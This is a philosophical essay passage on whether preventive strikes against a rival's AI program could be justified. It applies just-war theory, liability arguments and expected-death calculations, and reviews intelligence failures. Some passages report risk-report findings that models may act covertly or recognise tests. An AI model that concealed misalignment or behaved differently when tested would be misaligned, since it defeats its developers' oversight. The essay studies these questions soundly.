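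According to McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), traditional theorists hold that everyone begins with a right not to be attacked, and that soldiers become legitimate targets by threatening others. These theorists call people "innocent" if they are currently harmless, whether or not they are guilty of wrongdoing. The soldiers attacked in a preventive war are, by definition, not yet threatening anyone, so on the traditional view such a war has no legitimate targets.

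Jeff McMahan, in "Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent" (2006), rejects that account of innocence. He thinks people become liable to attack through moral responsibility for an unjust threat, whether or not they carry weapons. This doesn't obviously help the attacker, because people who have not yet done wrong would seem not to be responsible for anything. David Rodin, another revisionist, goes further in "The Problem with Prevention" (2007), arguing that preventive war fails as self-defence because its targets have not yet made themselves liable, and that an appeal to good consequences doesn't justify it either.

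McMahan imagines a five-year-old boy with a rare combination of genes. More than 99% of people with these genes become serial killers, even after the best treatment. The boy torments animals but has committed no crime. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to lock him away for life if nothing gentler would protect others, but this would be closer to quarantine than to punishment. The boy would still have his rights, and the authorities would be overriding them. They would owe him as normal and happy a life as they could arrange, and they could not kill him merely because killing was more reliable.

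A state that bombs people who have done nothing wrong is in the same moral position as the boy's jailers, except that it can't compensate the dead. McMahan thinks even careful defences of preventive force neglect this concern. In his *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, he agrees with most of the political scientist's proposals for dealing with threats that are serious but not imminent, but objects that Doyle only hints at this moral constraint when he says that self-defence requires a responsible party.

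### Becoming liable before an attack

McMahan thinks preventive force does not always wrong its targets, because a person can become liable to it in several ways without having attacked anyone.

One way to become liable to preventive force is through an earlier offence. A violent man holds his wife captive in their house for the two days before he leaves on a long military posting, and she has good reason to believe he will kill her before he leaves. The captivity alone would not justify killing him, and his attack is not imminent. But McMahan thinks the captivity and the threat to her life together could justify killing him in his sleep. The husband has already wronged her in a way that permits some defensive force, and the captivity makes the later attack easier and is evidence that it will come. Cheating on his taxes would not make him liable to preventive force, because it would have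 no connection to the danger.

McMahan applies this to Iraq in 2003. If Iraq had possessed an arsenal of forbidden weapons, it would have been breaking the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War and increasing the danger of a later attack. The breach might therefore have made Iraq liable to preventive action, though not to a full-scale war over the breach alone. Iraq had no such weapons, and McMahan adds that there was no good reason to think it did.

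No agreement of this kind covers AI. A country that smuggled chips in breach of another country's export rules would gain the means to build a dangerous system, but breaking those rules would not justify bombing it. McMahan's reasoning would apply much better to a country that had joined the draft treaty containing *Article XII* and then secretly begun to build superintelligence, because the secret work would wrong the other members, put them in greater danger and cast doubt on the country's intentions.

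Conspiracy can also make someone liable to be attacked. McMahan imagines that you have a disease that will leave you paralysed in a week. An old enemy has written a detailed plan to kill you in hospital, the police don't believe you, and no other hospital can keep you alive. It seems justified to kill him now. Unlike the boy with the dangerous genes, he has already taken the first steps toward killing you.

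McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor was legitimate on similar grounds. He points out that Iraq had plenty of oil for making electricity, and that an official Baghdad newspaper had said the reactor was meant for use against the "Zionist enemy". He also claims that the raid caused no casualties, but it killed eleven people. Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had no organised weapons program before the raid. Iraq was hostile to Israel, but evidence of hostility is weaker than evidence of a plan, and an attacker in a hurry can easily mistake hostility for a plan.

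McMahan goes further, arguing that a settled intention can be enough. If your enemy has made no plans but has firmly decided to kill you once you are paralysed, his decision has already put you in much greater danger, and he is responsible for that. A government that feared a rival's private ambitions could use this argument. But McMahan admits that nobody can measure intentions directly, and that governments' intentions are much harder to read than individuals' because leaders disagree and face conflicting pressures.

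McMahan also notes that the people who plan a war are rarely the ones a preventive attack would kill. The soldiers may know nothing of the plan, and some will have left the army before the war begins. Volunteers may share some responsibility because they agreed in advance to fight when ordered. Conscripts have much less, so an attacker would need a much stronger reason to kill them. He concludes that preventive war could be just in principle but would be very hard to justify in practice.

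### Luban's exception

In "Preventive War" (2004), the American philosopher and law professor David Luban asks which rule would be best if states mostly followed it. He rejects a general permission to strike emerging threats because it would make war a normal part of politics. States constantly build weapons, form alliances and move troops, and under such a rule any of these decisions might justify an attack. Reasonable people would disagree about the danger, frightened leaders would judge it badly, and afterwards nobody could find out whether the feared attack would have come. The permission would also make rivals more dangerous to one another, because each would know that the other might lawfully strike first and would have more reason to strike before it did.

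But Luban also takes seriously the argument that Britain and France should have fought Hitler in the mid-1930s. Hitler had glorified violence for years and practised it at home, and he was rearming Germany. Luban therefore makes an exception for what he calls rogue states, which are militaristic, have an ideology that approves of violence and a record of acting on it, and are building up the capacity to threaten others. He thinks an attack by such a state may be so probable that it is morally equivalent to an imminent one, even if it is years away. He allows only the likely victim to act on this exception. Luban thought that if Iraq had been building nuclear weapons, Iran or Israel might have had a right to attack it, but the United States would not.

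Luban wants evidence from a rival's history, policies and probable intentions, not just a high probability of attack. If a rival has a 10% chance of attacking each year, the chance that it will attack at some point passes 80% after a little more than fifteen years. Luban thinks it would be absurd to call that attack imminent today, since a 10% chance suggests that the rival does not currently mean to attack. The calculation mostly reflects accidents and changes of mind.

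His exception also does not cover threats to prosperity. Japan feared in 1941 that the American navy could cut off its imports, but Luban thinks that if a doctrine would justify the attack on Pearl Harbor, that is a sign the doctrine has gone wrong. This limit matters for AI because one fear of governments that worry about it is that a rival's economy will outgrow theirs.

### When the danger is a monopoly

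The clearest case is again the one in which spies have a copy of a rival government's plan to use a nearly finished superintelligence to disarm other nuclear powers. This comes close to meeting Walzer's test, because the plan shows intent, the program is active preparation, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. Once the system was running, the victims might have no means of resistance left. Vattel would probably accept the use of force here too. Grotius might as well, if the document was genuine and the decision was final, though he would have worried that the danger was not yet immediate.

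The plan need not involve killing anybody. Walzer's rule protects political independence, and a state loses that independence if it surrenders because resistance has become hopeless. A plan to win most of the world's markets by selling better software would be different, because it would not conquer other countries even if it impoverished them.

The case for attacking is much weaker without a captured plan. Almost every government says it wants to lead in AI, and by Walzer's standard such talk is at most boasting. A large training run is hardly better evidence of intent, because a country that wanted only better medicines and faster growth would train much the same system. Leaders may not even know what they would do with overwhelming power until they had it. Rivals would be afraid anyway, for the reasons James Fearon gives in his argument about declining powers. But Walzer denies that fear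 alone gives anyone a right to strike first, and here the danger depends on a choice the other government has not made.

In a note about bluffing, McMahan considers a man who makes a credible threat he does not intend to carry out. If the victim reasonably begins to defend himself, McMahan thinks the bluffer bears the main responsibility for what follows. A president who announced that his country would use superintelligence to force others into submission might therefore be partly to blame for an attack, even if he meant the announcement only for voters. It is harder to see how the engineers would be to blame for the speech.

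Luban's exception does not fit the leading AI powers well. American officials would cite China's threats against Taiwan and its 1979 invasion of Vietnam as a record of aggression, and Chinese officials would cite the American wars against Iraq and Iran. Each side would consider the other's record worse. McMahan made a similar point about the American case against Iraq. That case rested mainly on Iraq's weapons, recent aggression and threatening language, and critics replied that all of this was also true of the United States. Restricting preventive force to likely victims would not exclude many states either, since every state could claim to be a likely victim of a government that ruled a superintelligence.

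Even if the intent were clear, the attacker would have to ask who shared it. The leaders who adopted the plan would be liable, as would officials and engineers who knew of it and kept working to carry it out. Most of the staff would probably believe they were making a commercial product. They would resemble McMahan's uninformed conscripts, but with a better claim to be left alone, because they never agreed to take part in a war.

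### When the danger is an accident

A government that risks losing control of AI doesn't meet the first element of Walzer's test, and McMahan's conspiracy argument doesn't apply to it. Luban considers a similar case when he asks whether a consistent doctrine of preventive war could stop at terrorism. Toxic waste from across the border can kill people just as terrorists can, so the doctrine would seem to permit attacks on polluters, and eventually on countries that knowingly emit large amounts of greenhouse gas. Luban takes this as a reason to keep the doctrine narrow and to exclude dangers that don't come from deliberate hostile acts.

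A defender of force could reply that climate change is gradual and leaves time to negotiate, while an escaped superintelligence might kill everyone before anyone could respond. Luban's main worry is that a broad rule would produce too many wars. A rule limited to threats of extinction might produce very few, but only if states agreed about which programs pose that threat. At present, a government that wanted to attack a rival for some other reason could easily find a respected scientist to say that the rival's program threatens extinction.

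People can be liable for dangers they do not intend. Imagine a tenant is making an experimental fuel in his apartment kitchen. He hopes to sell it and means no harm, but he knows that about one batch in ten would blow up the building. He won't stop, there are no police, and the neighbours can't move out. The neighbours may surely break down his door and wreck his equipment. If he fought them off and they could stop him only by seriously injuring him, most people would allow that too, and many would allow killing him. The tenant is reckless because he knowingly imposes an unreasonable risk on others.

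This case is easier than McMahan's examples in one respect, because the tenant is already imposing the risk and the neighbours don't have to predict that he will form a wicked intention. The comparison works for a state that has begun a dangerous training run, or is about to begin one with full knowledge of the danger. A state that is still building a data center is more like a tenant who has bought a stove, so the comparison works less well there.

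The case would be different if the tenant had studied his fuel carefully and believed it was safe. He might be negligent if he had overlooked something obvious, but he would be blameless if any competent chemist would have agreed with him. Philosophers disagree about whether force may be used against blameless people. Grotius allowed it against a sleepwalker, a madman or a soldier who mistakes you for someone else, because he thought the right of self-defence comes from self-preservation and not from the attacker's guilt. Among modern philosophers, Judith Jarvis Thomson agreed that you may kill an innocent person who is about to kill you, while Michael Otsuka argued that this is no more permissible than killing a bystander.

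These arguments assume that the innocent person is the one who poses the danger. McMahan (1994) explains that some writers call a harmless person "materially innocent" to distinguish harmlessness from moral innocence. The sleepwalker is morally innocent but not materially innocent. An engineer asleep at home the night before a training run is innocent in both senses. If an AI system escapes, it will be the immediate danger, and nobody needs a theory of liability to justify destroying a machine that is attacking people.

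On McMahan's own theory, people can easily become liable for the risks they impose. In a 2005 article he imagined a conscientious driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if there is no other way to survive, because the driver chose to do something that carries a small risk to others, and the pedestrian did not. On this view, a reckless AI developer can certainly be liable, since even a careful driver can be.

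But if so little responsibility is enough to make someone liable, many other people may be liable too. Investors pay for AI research, customers pay subscriptions, and voters elect the governments that permit it. Seth Lazar has pressed this objection against McMahan's account of war, arguing that a low standard of responsibility exposes many ordinary civilians to attack, while a high one protects many of the soldiers whom a just army must fight. McMahan can reply that liability comes in degrees, and that someone with a tiny share of responsibility is liable to very little harm. The liability of an AI company's staff would therefore depend on what they know, what they contribute and whether they could stop the work.

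The people most responsible would be officials or executives who had read credible warnings and had the power to halt the run, but ordered it anyway. Their best excuse, which they often give, is that somebody less careful would build the system if they did not. If that is true, they are less to blame, but the attacker also has less reason to harm them, since the danger would continue without them. If it is false, it does not reduce their blame.

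Engineers vary much more in how responsible they are. An engineer who designs a training run while privately thinking it might kill everyone is reckless, though less responsible than the executive who could cancel it. One who has studied the arguments and sincerely believes the danger is remote may be wrong without being reckless, since many experts believe the same. Another may have joined the company to make its models safer. If that work succeeds, it lowers the risk to everyone, and killing this engineer in an attack could make the next system more dangerous.

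Cleaners, guards and electricians are not liable, because they don't control what the company builds and may not know what the machines are doing. Walzer distinguishes munitions workers, who make what soldiers need to fight, from people who supply what soldiers need to live, such as food. He holds that an army may attack munitions workers, but only in their factory. By analogy, an engineer working on the dangerous run might be a target at work but not at home, and a cleaner would never be a target.

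An attacker who expected to kill cleaners would have to argue that their deaths were a lesser evil than the catastrophe. The cleaners would keep their full rights, as the dangerous boy would, and the attacker would be infringing them. Grotius thought that the law of nature alone might permit someone fleeing for his life to kill people who innocently stand in his way, but that charity, which requires us to value our neighbour as ourselves, forbids it. Most modern philosophers would allow an exception if enough lives were at stake, and preventing human extinction is as strong a case as there could be. The attacker would still need good evidence that the attack would prevent extinction.

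If the catastrophe were certain to kill the cleaners along with everyone else, an attack would take from them only the time they had left. But if they would probably have survived, the attack takes away whole lives to remove a risk, and the fact that they too were at risk does not answer their objection to being killed.

Suppose the tenant's next batch would have been one of the nine harmless ones. Some philosophers would say that he was not a threat, and that the neighbours who killed him made a reasonable but terrible mistake. Others would say that risking people's lives wrongs them even if no harm would have followed. McMahan leans towards the second view in his remarks about intention, where he holds the enemy responsible for putting you at greater risk, but he also calls an attack on someone who posed no threat objectively unjust. The second view seems more useful for AI. Nobody could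 judge an attack by whether the unfinished system would have escaped, because the attack would destroy the means of finding out.

The country developing the AI also has ordinary interests in its program, and a risk is not unreasonable just because it crosses a border. Airlines and chemical plants impose risks on foreigners all the time. If the pessimists are right, AI is different because the possible harm is unlimited and the people exposed to it have no say. But if the attacker's own companies are running equally dangerous experiments, they impose the same risk on those people, and the attacker's officials are no less liable than those of the country it wants to bomb.

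### Is imminence only a stand-in for necessity?

Most of these writers would forbid an attack on the unfinished program or allow it only under very strict conditions, partly because the harm is not imminent. Many philosophers now doubt that imminence matters in itself.

The legal scholar Paul Robinson imagined a kidnapper who announces that he will kill his prisoner in a week. The kidnapper brings food each morning, which gives the prisoner a chance to kill him and escape. It would be perverse to make the prisoner wait until the seventh morning, especially if the chance might not come again. He may act on the first day because killing the kidnapper is already necessary, though the threat is not imminent. A distant threat usually leaves time for less violent responses, so imminence is a good sign of necessity. But if only one of the two is present, the argument goes, necessity should decide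 whether force is allowed.

McMahan adds that all defence is preventive, since nobody can defend himself against harm that has already happened. Even someone who has begun an attack might repent or collapse, so the victim always acts on a prediction. McMahan concedes that an imminent attack normally provides better evidence than a distant one, but the paralysis example shows that this is not always true.

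In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, Ezekiel Vergara compares a 5% chance that a neighbour will attack in three days with a 95% chance that it will attack in ten years. In both cases, the threatened state can defend itself only by striking now. Vergara finds force easier to justify in the second case and concludes that the difference between pre-emption and prevention is how certain the attack is. He suspects that philosophers have focused on time because of what Derek Parfit called our bias towards the near.

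John Huntsman's *Just Strike* (2018), a thesis he wrote as a US Air Force major, turns the lawyers' last-window reading into a moral test. The test lets a commander strike first once the decision can't be put off any longer, provided the commander justifiably believes that an unjust aggressor is poised to attack and that the strike is proportionate.

On this reasoning, a state might have to decide whether to attack an AI program long before any harm was imminent, because copies of a finished system may be out of reach. A state that waited until the system began to do damage would be like the prisoner who waited until the seventh morning and found that the kidnapper had stopped bringing food. If preventing extinction really requires acting this month, it seems absurd to let everyone die because the deaths would not occur until next year.

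The best reply is that the kidnapper is an easy case because he has already locked up his victim and declared that he will kill him. His guilt is so plain that the example tests only whether force is necessary. Without that guilt, the case is like that of the boy with the dangerous genes, whom nobody may kill even if killing him is the surest protection. Kimberly Kessler Ferzan has argued along these lines that imminence does more than indicate necessity, because self-defence is a response to aggression and an imminent attack is what shows that the other person has become an aggressor. Huntsman notes that Suzanne Uniacke even regards "preventive self-defence" as a contradiction in terms.

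This is too strict if it means that nobody can become liable until an attack is close. The kidnapper becomes liable on the first day, and the planner in the paralysis case becomes liable at his desk. But it does show that necessity alone cannot replace imminence. A state might need to kill a hundred blameless engineers to survive, but they would still be blameless.

The reply is stronger when applied to general rules than to single cases. Philosophers can stipulate that an attack is 95% certain, but a cabinet has to rely on estimates from officials who are frightened and may be under pressure to agree. Everyone can see an army crossing a plain, including the government that sent it, but judging the last moment at which an AI program can be stopped depends on a theory about computers, and the rival will have a different theory. If the rules allow both governments to act on such theories, each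 has to worry that the other thinks the moment has arrived, and that worry gives it a reason to strike. Even Vergara, who thinks certainty matters more than time, rejects preventive war, because he defines it as war against uncertain threats.

An advocate of force can answer that extinction is the only case in which a good general rule should give way, because no later generation would benefit from the precedent if everyone were dead. This is a serious answer, but the advocate is assuming that the case at hand is the exception, which is the point in dispute. The leaders deciding whether to attack cannot tell a mistaken belief that they face the exception from a correct one.

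How soon an attack will come probably has no moral importance in itself. An imminent attack normally provides strong evidence of danger and shows who is responsible for it, so a state that wants to strike earlier must establish both in another way. If it fears a monopoly, a captured plan could establish both. If it fears an accident, an explicit warning would help by giving the developers a chance to stop. If they understood the warning and went ahead anyway, their honest mistake would start to become recklessness.

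The warning would have to be credible. A rival that stands to gain from a halt has little credibility, and a company that ignores its warning may only be showing ordinary caution. A warning from the company's own scientists, or from experts chosen by both governments, would be much harder to dismiss. Officials and executives who overruled it would then be liable to at least some force, but the cleaners' liability would not increase.

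## How sure must the attacker be, and how much harm may it risk?

If an attack on an AI program started a war, most of the people killed would be as innocent as the cleaners at the data center, so their deaths too could be justified only as a lesser evil. The attacker therefore has to weigh deaths it may cause against deaths it may prevent, without knowing whether either will happen.

### Counting expected lives

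Proportionality and prospect of success come together in this comparison. If the danger is loss of control, a strike saves lives in expectation, or on average, only if:

*q* × *s* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *w* × *W* + *D*

The left side gives the deaths that the strike prevents. *q* is the chance that the program causes a catastrophe if nobody stops it, *s* is the chance that a strike stops it, and *r* is the chance that a rebuilt or rival program later causes the same catastrophe even if the strike succeeds. *L* is the number of lives at stake. On the right, *w* is the chance that the strike leads to general war, *W* is the number of people such a war would kill, and *D* is the number the strike kills directly.

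The figures in this example are invented. Suppose *q* is 5%, *s* is 50%, *r* is 80% and *L* is 8 billion. The strike has a 50% chance of stopping the program and, if it does, a 20% chance of making a lasting difference, so its overall chance of success is 10%. It prevents 40 million expected deaths. If *w* is 5% and *W* is 1 billion, it risks 50 million expected deaths, and the government should not attack. If *q* is 20% instead, the strike prevents 160 million expected deaths and passes the test. The break-even value of *q* is 6.25%. The raid itself might kill hundreds or thousands of people, too few to affect these totals significantly.

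Fairly small changes in the other inputs also reverse the verdict:

| Invented figures | Expected deaths prevented | Expected deaths risked | Does the strike pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures (*q* = 5%) | 40 million | 50 million | No |
| *q* = 5%, *s* = 75% | 60 million | 50 million | Yes |
| *q* = 5%, *r* = 70% | 60 million | 50 million | Yes |
| *q* = 5%, *w* = 2% | 40 million | 20 million | Yes |
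| *q* = 20% | 160 million | 50 million | Yes |
| *q* = 20%, *r* = 95% | 40 million | 50 million | No |
| *q* = 20%, *w* = 20% | 160 million | 200 million | No |
| *q* = 20%, *W* = 5 billion | 160 million | 250 million | No |

The last row is plausible. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in a 2022 Nature Food paper that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, so a war with China might kill fewer.

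*r* can matter as much as *q*, though people arguing about AI mostly focus on *q*, and the two are connected. Pessimists think *q* is high because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. If they are right, the next program to build one will be about as dangerous as the one the attacker destroyed, so *r* is probably high too. With *q* at 90% and *r* at 99%, the strike prevents only 36 million expected deaths and fails the test. Extreme pessimism is therefore a poor reason to bomb one program while others continue.

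An attacker could lower *r* by halting the other programs, including its own, or by using the delay to make AI safer. Past strikes on nuclear programs mostly caused delay. Delaney similarly argues that the value of a forced slowdown under MAIM depends partly on how much the extra time improves the odds of solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend.

The result is very different if a worldwide ban is already working and the target is a weak state without nuclear weapons. Suppose *r* is 20%, *w* is 1% and *W* is 10 million. If *q* is 5%, the strike would cause 100,000 expected deaths and prevent 160 million. It would pass even if *q* were one in ten thousand.

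Last resort also requires comparing the strike with the alternatives. Suppose talks have only a one in ten chance of stopping the program, but a deal would also bind other developers and so cut *r* to 20%. At a *q* of 20%, the talks prevent 128 million expected deaths without risking a war. The strike prevents 160 million but risks 50 million, for a net 110 million. The talks are therefore the better choice even though they will probably fail, and if they fail early enough, the government can still attack.

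The formula works less well for a strategic monopoly. A government that used superintelligence to dominate the world might kill very few people, so *L* would be small even though the loss was enormous. Just-war theory allows a state to kill in defence of its independence, but it has no settled answer to how many deaths independence is worth. A government that risked a billion lives to stay independent would be making that judgment for many countries without asking them.

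### Who causes the deaths, and who suffers them

A strike can pass the test and still be unjustified. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. When *q* is 20%, the strike prevents 3.2 expected deaths for each one it risks. A government that thinks a death it causes counts for more than 3.2 deaths it fails to prevent should therefore refuse to attack.

A government that bombs a nuclear power knows that retaliation is likely, so it bears at least some responsibility for the war deaths that follow. It might argue that it would not cause most of them, because the other government would have chosen to retaliate, and philosophers give some weight to such choices.

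The risks and benefits would also fall on different people. The United States and China together have about 1.75 billion inhabitants. If all of the billion war deaths fell in those two countries, the strike would give each inhabitant, on average, a 2.9% chance of dying in the war. At a *q* of 20%, it would cut each person's chance of dying from AI by two percentage points. Everyone else would get the same reduction without the added risk from war. A strike that saves lives overall could therefore make the attacking government's own citizens more likely to die.

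### Future generations and very small probabilities

If AI killed everyone, no later generations would exist. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, and that the gap between those two wars is greater than the gap between the 99% war and peace. Suppose *L* includes a trillion future people, another invented figure. Even at a *q* of 5%, the strike saves 5 billion lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as it risks.

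But a general war might also end humanity's future, so the attacker has to compare two risks of extinction. At a *q* of 5%, the strike lowers the chance of extinction by AI by half a percentage point, but has a 5% chance of starting a war. It therefore reduces the overall risk only if fewer than one in ten such wars would cause extinction. Few researchers think the figure is as high as one in ten, so counting future generations usually favours the strike. It also makes the billion people who would die in the war almost irrelevant to the result, which many readers will see as a reason not to count this way.

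Philosophers disagree about whether future people should count like this. Unlike someone killed in a war, a person who is never conceived doesn't exist to lose anything. A government could care a great deal about humanity's survival without thinking that a trillion possible people have claims that outweigh those of the living.

The larger *L* is, the smaller *q* can be for the strike to pass. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that the Earth alone could support at least ten million billion more human lives. If *L* is that large and the war cannot cause extinction, the strike passes whenever *q* is above one in 20 million. Nobody could show that the danger from an ambitious AI laboratory, or from many biology laboratories, was below that threshold. Critics object that this reasoning would permit almost any war.

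Yudkowsky described the general problem in 2007 and named it "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed mugger could demand your wallet by threatening harm so vast that even a tiny chance that he was telling the truth would outweigh the loss of the money.

Advocates of force can reply that they put the danger at 10%, 50% or more, so their argument doesn't rely on minute probabilities. This is a good answer for anyone who shares their estimates, but it doesn't help a government that merely hasn't ruled the danger out.

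Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some limit. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed one in ten thousand, because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, and such men do not worry about it. But a company could divide one dangerous project into many steps, each with a risk below the limit. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" that every solution has a serious drawback. Any theory must either sometimes give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one, sometimes pass up a vast gain to avoid a tiny risk, or abandon the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

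Whatever the answer to this puzzle, nobody can tell whether a strike would raise or lower the chance of extinction when *q* is one in 20 million. The target might rebuild in secret and with less care, or the attack might wreck an agreement that would have made everyone safer. These outcomes are at least as likely as the danger, so such a small risk gives no clear reason to attack.

### How well does anyone know *q*?

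Estimates of the danger differ widely. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction was about 5% (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 0.38%. AI has advanced a lot since then, so some of these forecasters may have changed their minds.

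Some developers are more worried. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10%, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that he meant within the next decade.

Estimates can also shift quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes 89 people who attended a discussion at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the discussion to 70% after it, although no new evidence about any AI program had appeared. They had chosen to come, so they don't represent the public.

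With the other invented figures unchanged, the strike prevents 3 million expected deaths if *q* is 0.38% and 560 million if *q* is 70%. An attacker could reach either verdict by choosing which experts to rely on.

But none of these is really an estimate of *q*. The surveys cover AI in general, often over decades, while an attacker needs to know the danger from one program that it might destroy this year. The surveys also don't all cover the same catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Such a catastrophe could kill 800 million people instead of 8 billion, which would make *L* ten times smaller.

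Developers know most about their own systems, but they mostly describe the danger in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considers it very unlikely that the company's models have severe and pervasive misalignment (a tendency to act against the developers' intentions) that nobody has noticed. The company admits that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and may more often recognise when they are being tested.

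Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the nonprofit METR, examined this part of the company's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

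This supports both sides of the argument about force. If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, the danger will grow as they improve, possibly quickly. But the reviewers could not assign a probability to the danger that worried them, even though they had read the company's internal version of the report. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less information.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR calls the science of loss of control "nascent". She argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. She thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be, even over the next few months, because AI research done by AI might suddenly speed up. She also thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for outsiders to confirm or refute.

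The lack of an agreed danger threshold makes this harder. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list defining such thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and have no clear test of success. Delaney considers recursive self-improvement the most plausible red line but finds it blurred, because AI takes over research gradually. A country could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs without ever obviously crossing the line.

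Even a written threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold for how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had extensive private data from a cooperating company, while an attacker would have to judge a secretive rival by a threshold the rival had never accepted.

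### Iraq, missiles and a Chinese ship

Governments have acted on small probabilities before. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Treating a 1% chance as a certainty makes the expected benefit of an attack look a hundred times larger than it is.

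The invasion of Iraq sixteen months later shows how such reasoning can go wrong. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about these weapons. Much of the evidence on biological weapons came from one Iraqi informant, whom German intelligence would not let the Americans question freely. The war and the fighting that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

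Besides facing political pressure, the agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 and were determined not to do so again. Saddam Hussein had deceived inspectors for years, so analysts took a lack of evidence as a sign that he was hiding things well. An attacker could make the same mistake about AI. If a model behaves safely in a test, the attacker may suspect that it detected the test and would behave differently outside it. That suspicion could be correct, but if the attacker treats good test results as signs of concealment, the target has no way to show that its program is safe.

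The "missile gap" is an example of overestimating a rival. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians, including John F. Kennedy, believed that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range missiles than the United States. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American analysts to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the United States was ahead.

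*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026) applies the comparison to AI and argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down have misread China's capabilities. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) offers some evidence for this, putting the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. Estimates of the gap between the best models are much smaller. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites estimates that China's openly released models are three to about seven months behind, but its unreleased models are harder to assess.

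In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) answers that falling behind in AI would be worse than falling behind in missiles. He argues that the United States could always have built more missiles, but a country whose AI is building better AI might pull ahead permanently. He takes the argument from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which sells AI-driven weapons. Brose has a commercial interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make it false. A better objection is that AI building better AI would help whichever country has more chips, and Parrack argues that computing power will matter more as AI takes over research.

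Even a Chinese lead in AI would not prove that China could dominate other states. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that such a lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds this danger "more asserted than demonstrated", because it is unclear how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Someone who cites a Chinese lead to justify a strike has to explain how that would happen.

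The United States responded to the supposed missile gap by building more missiles. That was expensive and gave the Soviet Union a reason to do the same, but leaders on both sides could still change course when they got better information. An attack based on equally poor information would be irreversible.

The American military came close to making such a mistake with China in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026), an intelligence report described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces planned to intercept it. According to CNN's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes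 were in the air before officials looked more closely. They found that an analyst at a special operations command had used an AI chatbot, which had wrongly identified the cargo.

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, The Straits Times reports. China might also have only protested if the Americans had boarded the ship. But Biddle has good reason to complain that people who worry about rogue AI paid this episode too little attention. The chatbot made an ordinary error, rather than pursuing aims of its own, and people believed it.

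A ship's cargo is also much easier to establish than the aims and abilities of an unfinished AI system. Anyone who boarded the ship could have looked in the containers, but a strike on a data center would destroy much of the evidence. Intelligence agencies are likely to use AI to sort through what they collect about foreign AI programs, so the case for a strike could contain this kind of mistake too.

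### What should count as proof?

Courts demand more certainty when an accusation is more serious. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice did not accept this because the evidence was not certain enough for so serious a charge.

Nobody could prove that an unfinished AI system would cause a catastrophe, so requiring complete certainty would rule out every strike. But much of the case for a strike rests on ordinary facts, such as whether the rival is preparing a certain training run and whether its scientists have warned their superiors. The attacker should be nearly certain of such facts, as a criminal court would be. It should also be nearly certain which other programs would continue after the strike, since *r* depends on them.

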